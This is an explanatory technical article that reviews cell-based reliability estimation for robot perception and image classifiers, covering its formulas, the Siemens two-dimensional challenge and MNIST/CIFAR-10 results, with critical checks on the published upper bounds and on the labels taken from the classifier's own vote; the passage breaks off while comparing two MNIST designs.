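# Case studies of cell-based reliability estimation for robot perception and image classifiers

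## How reliability is estimated from cells, and where it has been applied

A cell-based reliability model is a statistical method for estimating how often a trained classifier will give a wrong answer in use. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a camera image, to one of a fixed set of classes. The method divides the space of possible inputs into small regions, or cells, and measures how often the classifier errs in each one. It then adds up the error rates, giving more weight to cells that will receive more of the system's inputs. Researchers at the University of Liverpool, Heriot-Watt University and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl, part of the Ministry of Defence) developed the model between 2020 and 2023, mainly for robots that recognise objects. They call it the Reliability Assessment Model, or RAM.

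### Why accuracy and robustness each fall short

Someone who has to approve such a robot wants to know how likely it is to mislabel its next input. Developers usually have two figures that come close, test accuracy and robustness. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on labelled examples held back from training. Robustness is the degree to which the classifier keeps its answer when an input changes slightly.

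A supermarket checkout that recognises fruit with a camera might mislabel 1% of bananas and 20% of quinces. Its error rate would be 10.5% on a test set with equal numbers of both, but just under 2% in a shop where customers bring 95% bananas and 5% quinces. Software engineers call the probability distribution of a system's inputs in use its operational profile (OP). A test result applies to use only to the extent that the test set matches that profile.

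Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that accuracy testing also requires many inputs when the claim is a strong one. By a standard calculation, a tester needs about 30,000 independent inputs without a single error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 10,000. A test set also consists of isolated points, but neural networks are known for changing their answer when an input changes by an amount a person would hardly notice. An altered input that produces such an error is called an adversarial example.

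A robustness score has a different gap, because it does not measure whether answers are correct. A checkout that labels every fruit "banana" is perfectly robust, since changing the lighting never changes its answer, but it is wrong about every other fruit. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always outputs "dog". A plain robustness score also does not account for how often customers bring each kind of fruit.

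The quantity that the model estimates is the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, write it as an integral over the input space $X$:

$$\text{pmi} = \lambda = \int_{X} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

Here $I(x)$ equals 1 if the classifier gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $Op(x)$ is the probability density of the operational profile at $x$. The pmi is the share of inputs the classifier would mislabel in an endless series drawn independently from the profile. It adapts the probability of failure on demand, an older measure that safety engineers use for equipment such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant.

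For robustness, Dong and colleagues adopt a probabilistic definition close to that of Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Formal verification asks whether a small region around an input contains any adversarial example at all. Webb and colleagues ask what proportion of the region consists of them. For a region $\eta$ and a label $y$, the robustness of a classifier $M$ is

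$$R_M(\eta, y) = \int_{x \in \eta} I\{M(x) = y\}\; Op(x \mid x \in \eta)\, dx$$

which is the probability that a random input from the region receives the label $y$. Any label can stand in this formula, including a wrong one. For reliability, $y$ has to be the correct label. The papers then speak of "astuteness" instead of robustness, and of "unastuteness" for its complement, $1 - R_M$. That complement is the cell error rate, the probability that a random input in the cell gets a label other than the correct one.

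A region can be given a single correct label only if every input in it has that label. To ensure this, the papers assume r-separation, which means that inputs with different correct labels are at least a distance $2r$ apart. They measure the distance between two images by the largest difference at any single pixel. In the fruit example, r-separation means that no photograph of a lemon becomes a photograph of a lime when every pixel changes by less than $2r$. Dong and colleagues take the property from a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues, who found that in the image collections they examined, $r$ was normally three to seven times the radius of the regions that robustness researchers commonly test. An assessor has to estimate $r$ from the closest pair of differently labelled examples in the available data. More data can lower this estimate but never raise it, so the estimate tends to be too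 large.

### The four steps when every cell can be tested

With two or three input variables an assessor can cover the whole input space with cells and test each of them.

The first step is to partition the input space into square cells. In pixel-wise distance, two points in the same cell are at most one side length apart, so a cell with sides shorter than $2r$ cannot contain points with different correct labels. The method uses a stricter rule and keeps the side length below the estimate of $r$.

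Next, each cell $c_i$ needs a weight $Op_i$, the probability that an input in use falls inside it. Counting data points per cell would give zero for most cells, since there are usually far more cells than data. The model uses kernel density estimation (KDE) instead, which places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. For $n$ data points $X_1, \dots, X_n$ the estimated density, in its one-dimensional form, is

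$$\widehat{Op}(x) = \frac{1}{nh} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the shape of the bump, often the bell curve, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. A small $h$ produces a spiky profile that follows every data point, a large one a profile that blurs real differences. The weight of a cell is the density at its centre times its volume $v_c$. To find the uncertainty of the weight, the authors draw new datasets from the original one with replacement, refit the density on each, and take the variance of the results at that point. This is the bootstrap. The variance of the weight is then $v_c^2$ times the variance of the density. None of this needs labels, so unlabelled recordings from the field will serve, provided that they represent the conditions of use.

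The third step measures the error rate $\lambda_i$ of each cell. A cell takes its correct label from the labelled data points inside it. If it has none, the assessor uses the majority vote of the classifier's own predictions. If the data points have conflicting labels, the assessor sets the cell's error rate to 1, the worst possible value. For the other cells, the assessor draws $n$ random inputs uniformly from the cell and calculates the share that the classifier gets wrong. This share, $\hat\lambda_i$, estimates the error rate with variance $\hat\lambda_i(1-\hat\lambda_i)/(n-1)$. Instead of sampling, the assessor can use a verification tool to prove part of a cell free of errors and count only the unproven remainder as error.

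What remains is to add up:

$$\text{pmi} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

Both factors are estimates, so the sum carries an uncertainty of its own. Write $p_i$ for the estimated weight of cell $i$ and $\tau_i^2$ for the variance of that estimate, and let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of the estimated error rate $\hat\lambda_i$. If all the weights and error rates are independent of one another, as the authors assume, the expected value is $\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = \sum_i p_i \hat\lambda_i$ and the variance is

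$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \hat\lambda_i^2 \tau_i^2 + p_i^2 \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 \tau_i^2 \Big)$$

The first term in the brackets carries the uncertainty about how often a cell occurs, the second the uncertainty about how often the classifier errs there, and the third, usually tiny, the two together. On the further assumption that the total follows a bell curve, an upper bound that holds with confidence $1-\alpha$ is

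$$Ub_{1-\alpha} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda] + z_{1-\alpha} \sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for the 97.5% bound that the papers report. An assessor can compare this bound with a required error rate.

Dong and colleagues describe the procedure intuitively as adding new test cases around each original example, giving them that example's label, and weighting each group in proportion to how often its kind of input occurs. They summarise it with the conceptual equation "reliability = generalisability × robustness", but the model's formulas do not multiply two such scores.

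### Three cells by hand

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formulas behave. Suppose the input space has three cells and the assessor tests each with 1,000 random inputs. The density estimate supplies the cells' weights, whose standard errors (square roots of the variances) are given in brackets.

| Cell | Weight | Errors in 1,000 | Contribution to pmi | Contribution to variance |
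|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 (0.02) | 2 | 0.0014 | 0.98 × 10⁻⁶ |
| B | 0.25 (0.02) | 20 | 0.0050 | 1.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| C | 0.05 (0.01) | 300 | 0.0150 | 9.55 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.0214 | 11.92 × 10⁻⁶ |

The estimated pmi is 0.0214, or about one error in 47 inputs. The standard deviation is 0.00345, and adding 1.96 times that to the estimate gives an upper bound of 0.0282. The plain average of the three error rates is 0.107, five times the pmi. The papers also report this unweighted average, which they call average cell unastuteness (ACU, here the average cell error). It would equal the pmi if all cells were equally likely.

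Cell C receives one input in twenty but accounts for 70% of the expected errors. It also accounts for 80% of the variance, nearly all of which comes from uncertainty about the cell's weight rather than its error rate. Ten times as many test inputs in every cell would lower the upper bound only from 0.0282 to 0.0274. To lower it much further in this example, the assessor would need more data on the operational profile, specifically on how often inputs of type C occur.

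### The version for images

The partition is impractical for images. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixel values, and even splitting the range of each in half produces $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$. Almost none of them would contain anything that looks like a digit. Dong and colleagues therefore change all four steps.

They estimate the operational profile in a compressed space produced by a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an image from that list. The space of these lists, called the latent space, had eight or sixteen dimensions in the benchmark studies, few enough for kernel density estimation to be practical. The reasoning is that features such as the shape of a stroke, rather than single pixels, determine an image's label. The estimation gives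 each image in the dataset a density, which becomes the image's weight.

Errors, however, have to be measured on pixels, because the classifier takes pixels as input. The method therefore decodes each point of the latent space back into an image and surrounds it with a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of it. In the pixel-wise measure, a ball of radius 0.1 contains every image in which no pixel value differs from that of the central image by more than 0.1. As with cells, the radius has to stay below the estimated $r$. A dataset of $n$ images yields $n$ balls, which form the sampling frame from which the assessor picks balls to test. The balls cover only the neighbourhood of the data, so the estimate excludes anything the system may meet elsewhere in the input space.

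Inside a ball, simple random sampling may never find an error. If one input in a million is misclassified, estimating the error rate to within about 10% takes about a hundred observed errors, which means about a hundred million runs of the network for a single ball. The image studies use multilevel splitting, which replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted this technique to neural networks.

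The method needs a measure of how close the classifier is to an error. Webb and colleagues use the score of the strongest competing class minus the score of the reference class; call it $s(x)$. It is negative while the answer holds and reaches zero when the answer flips. They took as reference the label that the network gives to the unaltered image, whereas a reliability estimate requires the correct label. For rising levels $L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K$, with $L_0 = -\infty$ and $L_K = 0$, the error probability factorises:

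$$P(s(x) \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(x) \ge L_k \mid s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

The algorithm starts with a few hundred or thousand random points in the ball and sorts them by $s$. It sets the first level so that a fixed fraction of the points, normally a tenth, lies above it. It discards the points below the level and duplicates the rest until the set is back to its original size. It then moves each copy in a series of small random steps that keep it above the level, so that the copies spread out again. It repeats this process with a new level each time until the level reaches zero. With a fraction of one tenth, an event with a probability of one in a million takes six levels. At 1,000 points per level, that is about 6,000 points, multiplied by the number of random moves for each, compared with a hundred million for simple sampling. If a ball contains no errors, the levels would approach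 zero without ever reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop the run when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and record the estimate as zero.

Even so, testing every ball may cost too much. The assessor picks $k$ balls at random from the sampling frame, with replacement, and takes a weighted average of their error rates. With $w_i$ for the estimated density of ball $i$, $\hat\lambda_i$ for its estimated error rate and $W$ for the sum of the $k$ densities, equations 14 and 15 of the journal article come to

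$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \hat\lambda_i$$

$$\mathbb{V}[\lambda] = \frac{1}{k-1} \Big( \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \hat\lambda_i^2 - \mathbb{E}[\lambda]^2 \Big)$$

The bracketed term in the second formula is the weighted spread of the error rates across the sampled balls, and dividing by $k-1$ makes it shrink as the sample grows. The upper bound follows as before.

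Unlike the earlier variance, this one treats the choice of balls as the only source of uncertainty, and it understates that uncertainty when a few balls carry most of the weight. It has no term for uncertainty about the weights or about a ball's error rate, which the authors assume is negligible. If the three invented cells are treated as three balls from a long list, these formulas again give an estimate of 0.0214, but the upper bound rises from 0.0282 to about 0.11, because three balls provide little evidence about the many untested ones. In a large sample, the bound can instead be too tight, because it tightens as $k$ grows even if the density estimate behind all the weights is poor.

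### Origins, funding and the systems studied

The idea first appears as a one-page illustration in a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) represent the input space as a line. Around each known input, a verification tool marks a stretch where the classifier's answer stays the same. If all points on the line are equally likely and the marked stretches leave a share $\epsilon$ of it uncovered, then the error rate is at most $\epsilon$. The tool might have faults, and a stretch might contain inputs with another correct label, so the assessor holds the bound only with some confidence $\theta$. The paper uses this as prior knowledge in a Bayesian calculation, and failure-free operation then strengthens the result. The bound also requires the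 classifier to be right about the known inputs themselves, which the illustration assumes but does not state.

The 2021 paper by Zhao, Huang and colleagues turned the illustration into a working model, with errors counted against the correct label and weights taken from the operational profile. It appeared at AISafety, a workshop of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and won the best-paper award, according to workshop slides by its first author, Zhao (2021), *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*. For images, it divided the latent space into cells, ranked them by weight and tested only the heaviest, and it gave no variance for the results. The later journal article replaced this with the random sample of norm balls. Dong and colleagues published that article in 2023 in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*, after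 a preprint in December 2021 and a revision in 2022. It added the robots, the clinical tool and a full set of safety-argument templates.

Much of this work belonged to SOLITUDE, a project on safety arguments for autonomous underwater vehicles that Dstl funded from 2020 to 2022. Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool led it, and Sen Wang led the Heriot-Watt side. According to the University of Liverpool's project page, *SOLITUDE*, the team planned a demonstration on two real vehicles, a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon. The journal article uses a simulated BlueROV2 and lists trials in a physical wave tank as planned work. Funding also came from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (as fellowships for Zhao and Banks) and, for the two later papers, the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme.

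The papers' shared authorship matters more than their funding when weighing the evidence. Xingyu Zhao, Alec Banks and Xiaowei Huang co-wrote all three papers, and Banks works for Dstl, which partly funded the research. Webb and colleagues, at Oxford, had no part in these papers, but their work supplies a component of the model rather than a test of it.

| System | Inputs | Real or simulated | Where and when |
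|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration of the idea | Points on a line | Neither; no data | Zhao and colleagues, 2020 |
| Classifiers for three artificial datasets | Points in a unit square | Synthetic | Zhao and colleagues, 2021; again in Dong and colleagues |
| MNIST classifiers | Images of handwritten digits | Real benchmark images | Zhao and colleagues, 2021; new method in Dong and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | Small colour images in ten classes | Real benchmark images | Zhao and colleagues, 2021; new method in Dong and colleagues |
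| Underwater vehicle (BlueROV2) | Camera images of six objects | Simulated | Dong and colleagues, 2021–2023 |
| Ground vehicle (Jackal) | Camera images of five traffic signs | Physical robot | Dong and colleagues, 2021–2023 |
| CORONET, a tool that supports hospital admission decisions for cancer patients with COVID-19 | Eleven input variables | Real clinical tool | Dong and colleagues, 2021–2023 |
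| BlueROV and Saab Seaeye Falcon | Not specified | Real vehicles, planned | University of Liverpool, 2020–2022 |

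## Synthetic two-dimensional data, where every cell can be tested

The simplest inputs in the published studies are points on a square, each given by two numbers between 0 and 1. A computer can test every cell of the square in minutes or hours, so the assessor does not need a compressed space, norm balls or a sample of cells. The studies use three such datasets. The classifiers are random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, rather than neural networks.

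### The Siemens challenge

The first dataset comes from a student competition that Siemens ran in 2021 through Siemens Mobility, its railway business. The company reduced the problem of certifying a classifier to one with only two inputs. It argued that if engineers cannot bound the error rate in this case, they can hardly do so for more complex problems. The inputs represent preprocessed sensor data, and the classifier might decide whether a traffic light is red or green.

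The setup is a game between an assessor and a safety expert. The assessor chooses a region $S$ of the unit square and a probability distribution $P$ over the square. He draws $n$ points from $P$ and labels each one red if it lies in $S$ and green otherwise. The safety expert trains a classifier on the labelled points. She must state an upper bound on the probability that the classifier will mislabel the next point from $P$, and justify every assumption behind the bound. In the cell-based model, $P$ is the operational profile and the probability she must bound is the pmi.

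Siemens noted that labelling a red point green could cause an accident, while labelling a green point red would waste only time or money. It suggested that a misclassification probability of $10^{-3}$ or lower could be enough for safety-related applications, but that safety-critical ones would need a much lower probability.

Each team received three labelled datasets. Teams that reached the second phase also had to label three new sets so that the jury could check the bounds. The competition drew 32 submissions. No team reached the target by theoretical argument, and in more than half of the cases the classifier did worse on the new data than its team had predicted. Siemens has kept the data-generating process secret so that others can still attempt the problem.

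### From labelled points to 62,500 cells

Dong and colleagues use the challenge as the running example for their method and count both kinds of error together. They searched the data for the closest points with different labels and estimated $r$ to be 0.004013. They then chose a cell side of 0.004, which divides the square into 250 × 250 cells, each with an area of 0.000016.

There are three types of cell. In a normal cell, the labelled data points all have the same label. An empty cell has no labelled data points, and the classifier's majority vote supplies the label. A cross-boundary cell contains points with conflicting labels and gets an error rate of 1.

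Cross-boundary cells cannot occur in the data the assessor used to estimate $r$, because two points in the same cell are at most 0.004 apart and the closest pair with different labels is further apart than that. The cautious value of 1 therefore applies only when new labelled data arrive. Empty cells are very common, since even 10,000 points could occupy at most 16% of the 62,500 cells.

This problem may well have no positive $r$. Unless the distribution leaves a gap along the border between $S$ and the rest of the square, red and green points can lie arbitrarily close together. The smallest distance between them in a dataset would then depend mainly on how many points the dataset contains. Dong and colleagues regard a small $r$ as a sign that a classification problem is hard. But they also report that the densest of their three datasets has the smallest estimate, as one would expect if the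 estimate shrinks as data accumulate.

The weights come from a density estimate built from bell-shaped bumps with a bandwidth of 0.2, selected by cross-validation (fitting the density to part of the data and scoring it on the rest). One bandwidth spans fifty cells, so the estimated profile is very smooth. Bumps near the edge also put part of their probability outside the square, where there are no cells. For evenly spread data, about 29% of the probability would fall outside, and the published formulas do not rescale the weights to a total of 1. This could lower the estimated pmi somewhat, though less for this dataset, where the data concentrate in the middle of the square.

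The assessor then tests each cell by simple random sampling. This took 0.04 seconds per cell, or about 42 minutes for the whole square.

### The published results

The two other datasets, which Dong and colleagues call DS-1 and DS-2, represent sparse and dense data. The journal article repeats the results for all three datasets that Zhao and colleagues had already published at the 2021 workshop, so the two papers count as one experiment.

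| | Siemens set | DS-1 (sparse) | DS-2 (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated $r$ | 0.004013 | 0.004392 | 0.002001 |
| Cell side | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Number of cells | 250 × 250 | 250 × 250 | 500 × 500 |
| Training error | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |
| Test error | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Average cell error | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Estimated pmi | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
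| Published 97.5% upper bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |

The average cell error of the Siemens classifier is far below its test error, which Dong and colleagues take as evidence that the classifier is robust. Its pmi is 64% higher than its average cell error, which they attribute to errors clustering along the border between red and green. That border runs near the middle of the square, where the data are densest, so the cells with errors get more than average weight. In DS-1 the profile is nearly flat, and the pmi is only 3% above the average cell error. In DS-2, where data are plentiful, Dong and colleagues find test error, average cell error and pmi more consistent with one another.

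Comparing the pmi with the average cell error is a fair test of the arithmetic. The two coincide under a flat profile and diverge when errors and data concentrate in the same place, as they should. Because the assessor tested every cell, the result contains no error from sampling cells.

These estimates are five to eight times higher than the suggested target of $10^{-3}$, so none of the three classifiers would meet it. However, the estimates include the harmless kind of error, which the papers do not report separately.

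### The estimates against the test errors

The test errors are harder to reconcile with the estimates. Dong and colleagues assume that the dataset is a sample from the operational profile. If the test points are too, the share of them that the classifier misclassifies is an unbiased estimate of the pmi, without cells, density estimates or votes. Yet the test error is 3.7 times the estimated pmi for the Siemens set, 9.7 times for DS-1 and 1.5 times for DS-2. It also exceeds the published upper bound in all three cases.

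The pmi is much closer to the average cell error than to the test error. It lies 13% of the way from the first to the second for the Siemens set, 0.4% for DS-1 and 16% for DS-2, although the paper describes it as a middle point between them. More importantly, a test error measured on points from the profile estimates the same quantity as the pmi, rather than marking one end of a range that contains the reliability. A large difference between the pmi and the test error therefore means that at least one of them is inaccurate.

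The upper bounds, which are very tight, may be part of the problem. For the Siemens set, the bound exceeds the estimate by less than 0.2%. In the method's formula, the bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. But the published bounds match, to within rounding, the estimate plus 1.96 times the value in the "variance" column, without the square root.

| | Siemens set | DS-1 | DS-2 |
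|---|---|---|---|
| Column headed "variance" | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
| Published upper bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |
| Recomputed without square root | 0.004899 | 0.008317 | 0.005253 |
| Recomputed with square root | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0080 |
| Test error, for comparison | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |

If the column contains standard deviations under the wrong heading, the bounds follow the formula. If it contains variances, the calculation left out the square root, and the correct bounds are nearly twice as high for the first two sets and about one and a half times as high for the third.

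The size of the numbers makes the wrong heading more likely. In the Siemens set, an average cell error of 0.002982 over 62,500 cells is equivalent to about 186 cells in which the classifier is always wrong. Together these cells contribute 0.004891 to the pmi, so their average weight is about 0.000026. For the variance formula to give 0.000004, the standard error of such a weight would have to be nearly six times the weight. For DS-1 and DS-2, it would have to be nine or ten times the weight. Sampling inside the cells contributes far too little to make up the difference. If 0.000004 is instead a standard deviation, the weights would have to be uncertain by only about 1%, which is plausible for a smooth density fitted to a few thousand points. This rough calculation does not settle the matter. Dong and colleagues state that their code, data and results are public, and a re-run on the Siemens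 set would take less than an hour at the speed they report.

If the heading is wrong, the bounds are still too tight, but for a different reason. The formula treats the weights of all cells as independent. When bumps extend over dozens of cells, an error in the density at one place shifts the weights of all the cells around it in the same direction, so the errors do not average out. If all the weights were 1% too low together, the standard deviation would be about 0.00005 instead of 0.000004. Even then, the upper bound for the Siemens set would rise only to about 0.0050, well below the measured 0.0180.

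### Whether chance or the weights could explain the gap

A small test set can give a high error rate by chance. Dong and colleagues do not give the number of test points for the synthetic sets, but we can estimate how many would be needed to rule out chance. The assumption fairest to the method is that the true pmi equals the higher of the recomputed bounds.

For the Siemens set, that means a true rate of 0.0088. A test set of 500 points would show an error rate of 0.0180 or more about 3.5% of the time, and one of 1,000 points about 0.4% of the time. Chance would therefore be a poor explanation for a test set of normal size, but a possible one for a small set. For DS-1, with a true rate of 0.0156, eight errors in 100 points would happen about once in 5,000 tests, and even four errors in 50 points would have a probability below 1%. Chance could therefore be a reasonable explanation only if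 the test set was tiny, and a printed error rate of 0.0800 requires at least 25 points.

On DS-2, by contrast, the estimate and the test may well agree. The test error of 0.0079 is just inside the recomputed bound of 0.0080, and a test set of fewer than about 2,000 points could easily produce that error even if the true rate were the estimated pmi of 0.0052.

The weights cannot account for the gap in the Siemens set either, at least with the paper's density estimate. In two dimensions, a bell-shaped bump with a bandwidth of 0.2 has a peak height of $1/(2\pi \times 0.2^2)$, or about 4, and an average of such bumps cannot be higher. No cell can therefore weigh more than about four times as much as it would under a flat profile. Given an average cell error of 0.002982, no arrangement of the data could have produced a pmi above 0.012, so the method could not have reproduced the test error of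 0.0180. That would require the density of inputs to be six times the average in the places where the classifier errs. In DS-1, whose profile the paper describes as relatively flat, it would need to be ten times the average.

The remaining possible source of error is the measured error rates of the cells. If the measured rates are too low, the mistake carries through every later step, even if the arithmetic is exact.

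### Labels from the classifier's own vote

The empty cells are a likely cause, because the classifier under test supplies the labels that count as correct there. Suppose an empty cell is entirely red, and the classifier labels 90% of the random points in it green. Green wins the vote and counts as correct, so the assessor records an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 90%. If the classifier labels every point green, the recorded error rate is zero.

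If a cell has a single correct label, using the most frequent answer as that label can make the measured error rate lower than the true rate, but never higher. The true rate is the share of answers that differ from the correct label. The measured rate is the share that differ from the most frequent answer, and no other label gives a smaller share. The two rates are equal when the correct label is the most frequent answer or ties for it. Otherwise, the measured rate is too low.

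Dong and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that in every cell the classifier does better than random guessing. With two classes, this means it is right more than half the time in every cell. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong if there are "failure regions" where the classifier does worse than random labelling, and suggest finding such regions with some new mechanism or paying people to label more of the data. A classifier with a misplaced border has such a region between its own border and the true one.

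The vote could make the estimate much too low. In a hypothetical example, the classifier labels every point green in a red patch with sides of 0.04. The patch covers 100 cells, or 0.16% of the square. Under a flat profile with 2,000 labelled points, about three of them fall inside the patch. The cells around those three points get the correct label and an error rate of 1, and the other 97 get a unanimous vote for green and an error rate of 0. The patch adds 0.0016 to the true pmi but only about 0.00005 to the estimate.

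If 0.16% of inputs fall inside the same patch, then on average 0.16% of the points in a test set do too, and each counts as an error, whereas in the cell-based sum an error at a labelled point affects only the tiny cell around it. This is a plausible reason for the estimates to fall below the test errors, and it fits the order of the three results. The gap is widest for DS-1, where sparse training data are most likely to leave whole patches or strips on the wrong side of the classifier's border, and narrowest for DS-2. The published figures do not prove this explanation, however, because they do not show how many cells got their labels by vote or how often the vote was wrong.

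The vote can also push the estimate up. Where the classifier's border crosses an empty cell, some of the random points get the minority answer and count as errors, even if the border matches the true one exactly. Averaged over all directions, a straight border leaves about 19% of each cell it crosses on the minority side. In a grid with cells of side 0.004, a border about three times as long as the side of the square would produce an average cell error of 0.003, the value reported for the Siemens set, with no real errors. The reported figure may not have arisen this way, but the figure alone is not enough to tell an accurate classifier from an inaccurate one with a border of similar length. This effect also makes the figure depend on cell size, and halving the side of the cells would roughly halve it.

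This weakens the paper's interpretation of a low average cell error. In an empty cell, the estimate measures how consistently the classifier answers, which is robustness in the plain sense and not astuteness. As an extreme example, a classifier that labels every point green on a square where half the inputs are red has a true pmi of 0.5. If 2,000 points have labels, about 1,000 of them are red, so at most about 1,000 cells get an error rate of 1, and the estimated pmi under a flat profile is at most 0.016. The classifier that always outputs "dog" would look almost as good in a space made up mostly of empty cells.

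Synthetic data offer an unusually direct way to measure these effects. Whoever chose the region $S$ can easily label any point in the square correctly and draw as many new points from $P$ as a precise test requires. Siemens has withheld this information for its own datasets, but a researcher could easily build new ones, run the method with the classifier's votes and again with the true labels, and compare both results with the true error rate. Dong and colleagues compare their estimates only with the test error and the average cell error.

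## Benchmark image classifiers: MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are public collections of labelled images that researchers routinely use to compare classifiers. Studies of them use the image version of the method. Each collection has 10,000 test images, enough to measure a test error to within one percentage point. We can therefore compare the estimates with test errors that depend little on chance, which was not possible for the synthetic sets.

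The research group published estimates for both datasets in the 2021 workshop paper and again, with a different design, in the later journal article. The two MNIST estimates differ by a factor of 77, although the classifier's reported test error is the same.

### The images and the networks

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with 6,000 in each of ten classes. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

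For MNIST, Dong and colleagues used a small network with a single hidden layer and about 204,000 parameters. For CIFAR-10, which is harder, they used a much deeper architecture, Deep Layer Aggregation, with about 15 million parameters.

The journal article adds a second version of each network, made by adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that the developers have altered to cause errors. Dong and colleagues replaced all the original training images with altered ones. Their program altered each image in ten steps, each time shifting the pixel values in a direction that increased the network's training loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce). Each step was 2/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so ten steps can change a pixel's value by at most 0.078.

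### The 2021 design: the most probable latent cells

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues compressed each MNIST image to eight numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to sixteen. They tested only the most probable cells in the resulting latent spaces, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10.

Because a latent cell contains no pixels, its error rate was measured by drawing a large number of points from the cell, decoding each into an image, and putting a norm ball around that image. The cell's error rate was the average error rate of these balls.

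| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions | 8 | 16 |
| Estimated $r$ in the latent space | 0.1003 | 0.1947 |
| Side of a latent cell | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| Cells tested | 170,000 | 23,000 |
| Test error | 0.0235 | 0.0853 |
| Average cell error | 0.1066 | 0.2381 |
| Estimated pmi | 0.0365 | 0.2344 |

Both estimates are higher than the test error, by a factor of 1.6 for MNIST and 2.7 for CIFAR-10. Higher estimates are expected because the method adds noise to the images, which usually makes them harder to classify. The MNIST pmi is about a third of the average cell error, so the network erred less often in the more probable cells. For CIFAR-10 the two figures are almost equal.

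Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover a set share of the operational profile, such as 99%, and then giving the remaining cells either the worst possible error rate or the average of the tested ones. They do not report what share the tested cells covered for the images, or which error rate they gave the rest.

The cell counts suggest that coverage could have been low. The study tested 2.4 cells per image for MNIST, but a cell in eight dimensions touches 6,560 others. If the density bumps around the images were as wide as a cell, the profile would extend over far more cells than the study tested. For CIFAR-10, the study tested fewer cells than there were images. Coverage could be high only if the density consisted of very narrow spikes, which would mostly reproduce the individual images in the dataset. If coverage was low, the estimates describe how the networks perform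 on the most typical inputs, and the rest of the profile is missing or filled in with an average.

### The later design: norm balls around the images

In the journal article, Dong and colleagues replaced the latent cells with norm balls, one for each image in the dataset, and drew a density-weighted random sample of them. They now measured $r$ in pixel space and obtained 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, which allowed them to use radii of 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. Random noise in an MNIST ball can therefore change each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range.

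| Network | Training error | Test error | Balls drawn ($k$) | Estimated pmi | Limit on the 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.0051 | 0.0235 | 70,000 | 0.000474 | 0.00064 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0173 | 0.0212 | 70,000 | 0.000177 | 0.00028 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.0190 | 0.0854 | 25,000 | 0.3152 | 0.321 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.0013 | 0.1628 | 25,000 | 0.0968 | 0.100 |

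Dong and colleagues show the upper bounds only as curves, so the last column is calculated from their variance formula. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the rate itself. The variance therefore cannot exceed $\mathbb{E}[\lambda](1-\mathbb{E}[\lambda])/(k-1)$, which limits how far the upper bound can lie above the estimate.

For the normally trained MNIST network, the pmi corresponds to about one error in 2,100 inputs, but the network made about one error in 43 on the test images. If the estimate were right and the test images came from the operational profile, we would expect about five errors in 10,000 images, but there were about 235. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and even the highest upper bound the formula allows is 37 times too low.

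The two MNIST estimates also conflict. The training and test errors in the two papers agree to four decimal places, so the classifier was very likely the same, yet the estimate fell from 0.0365 to 0.000474. The CIFAR-10 estimate rose by about a third, from 0.2344 to 0.3152.

### Where the 77-fold drop comes from

The later paper changed several parts of the early design at once. The early design tested regions of the latent space in order of probability, while the later one tested the surroundings of individual images at random. The later design also took each region's label from the image at the centre of the ball instead of from the latent cell, and its weight from the density at that image instead of from the probability of the cell.

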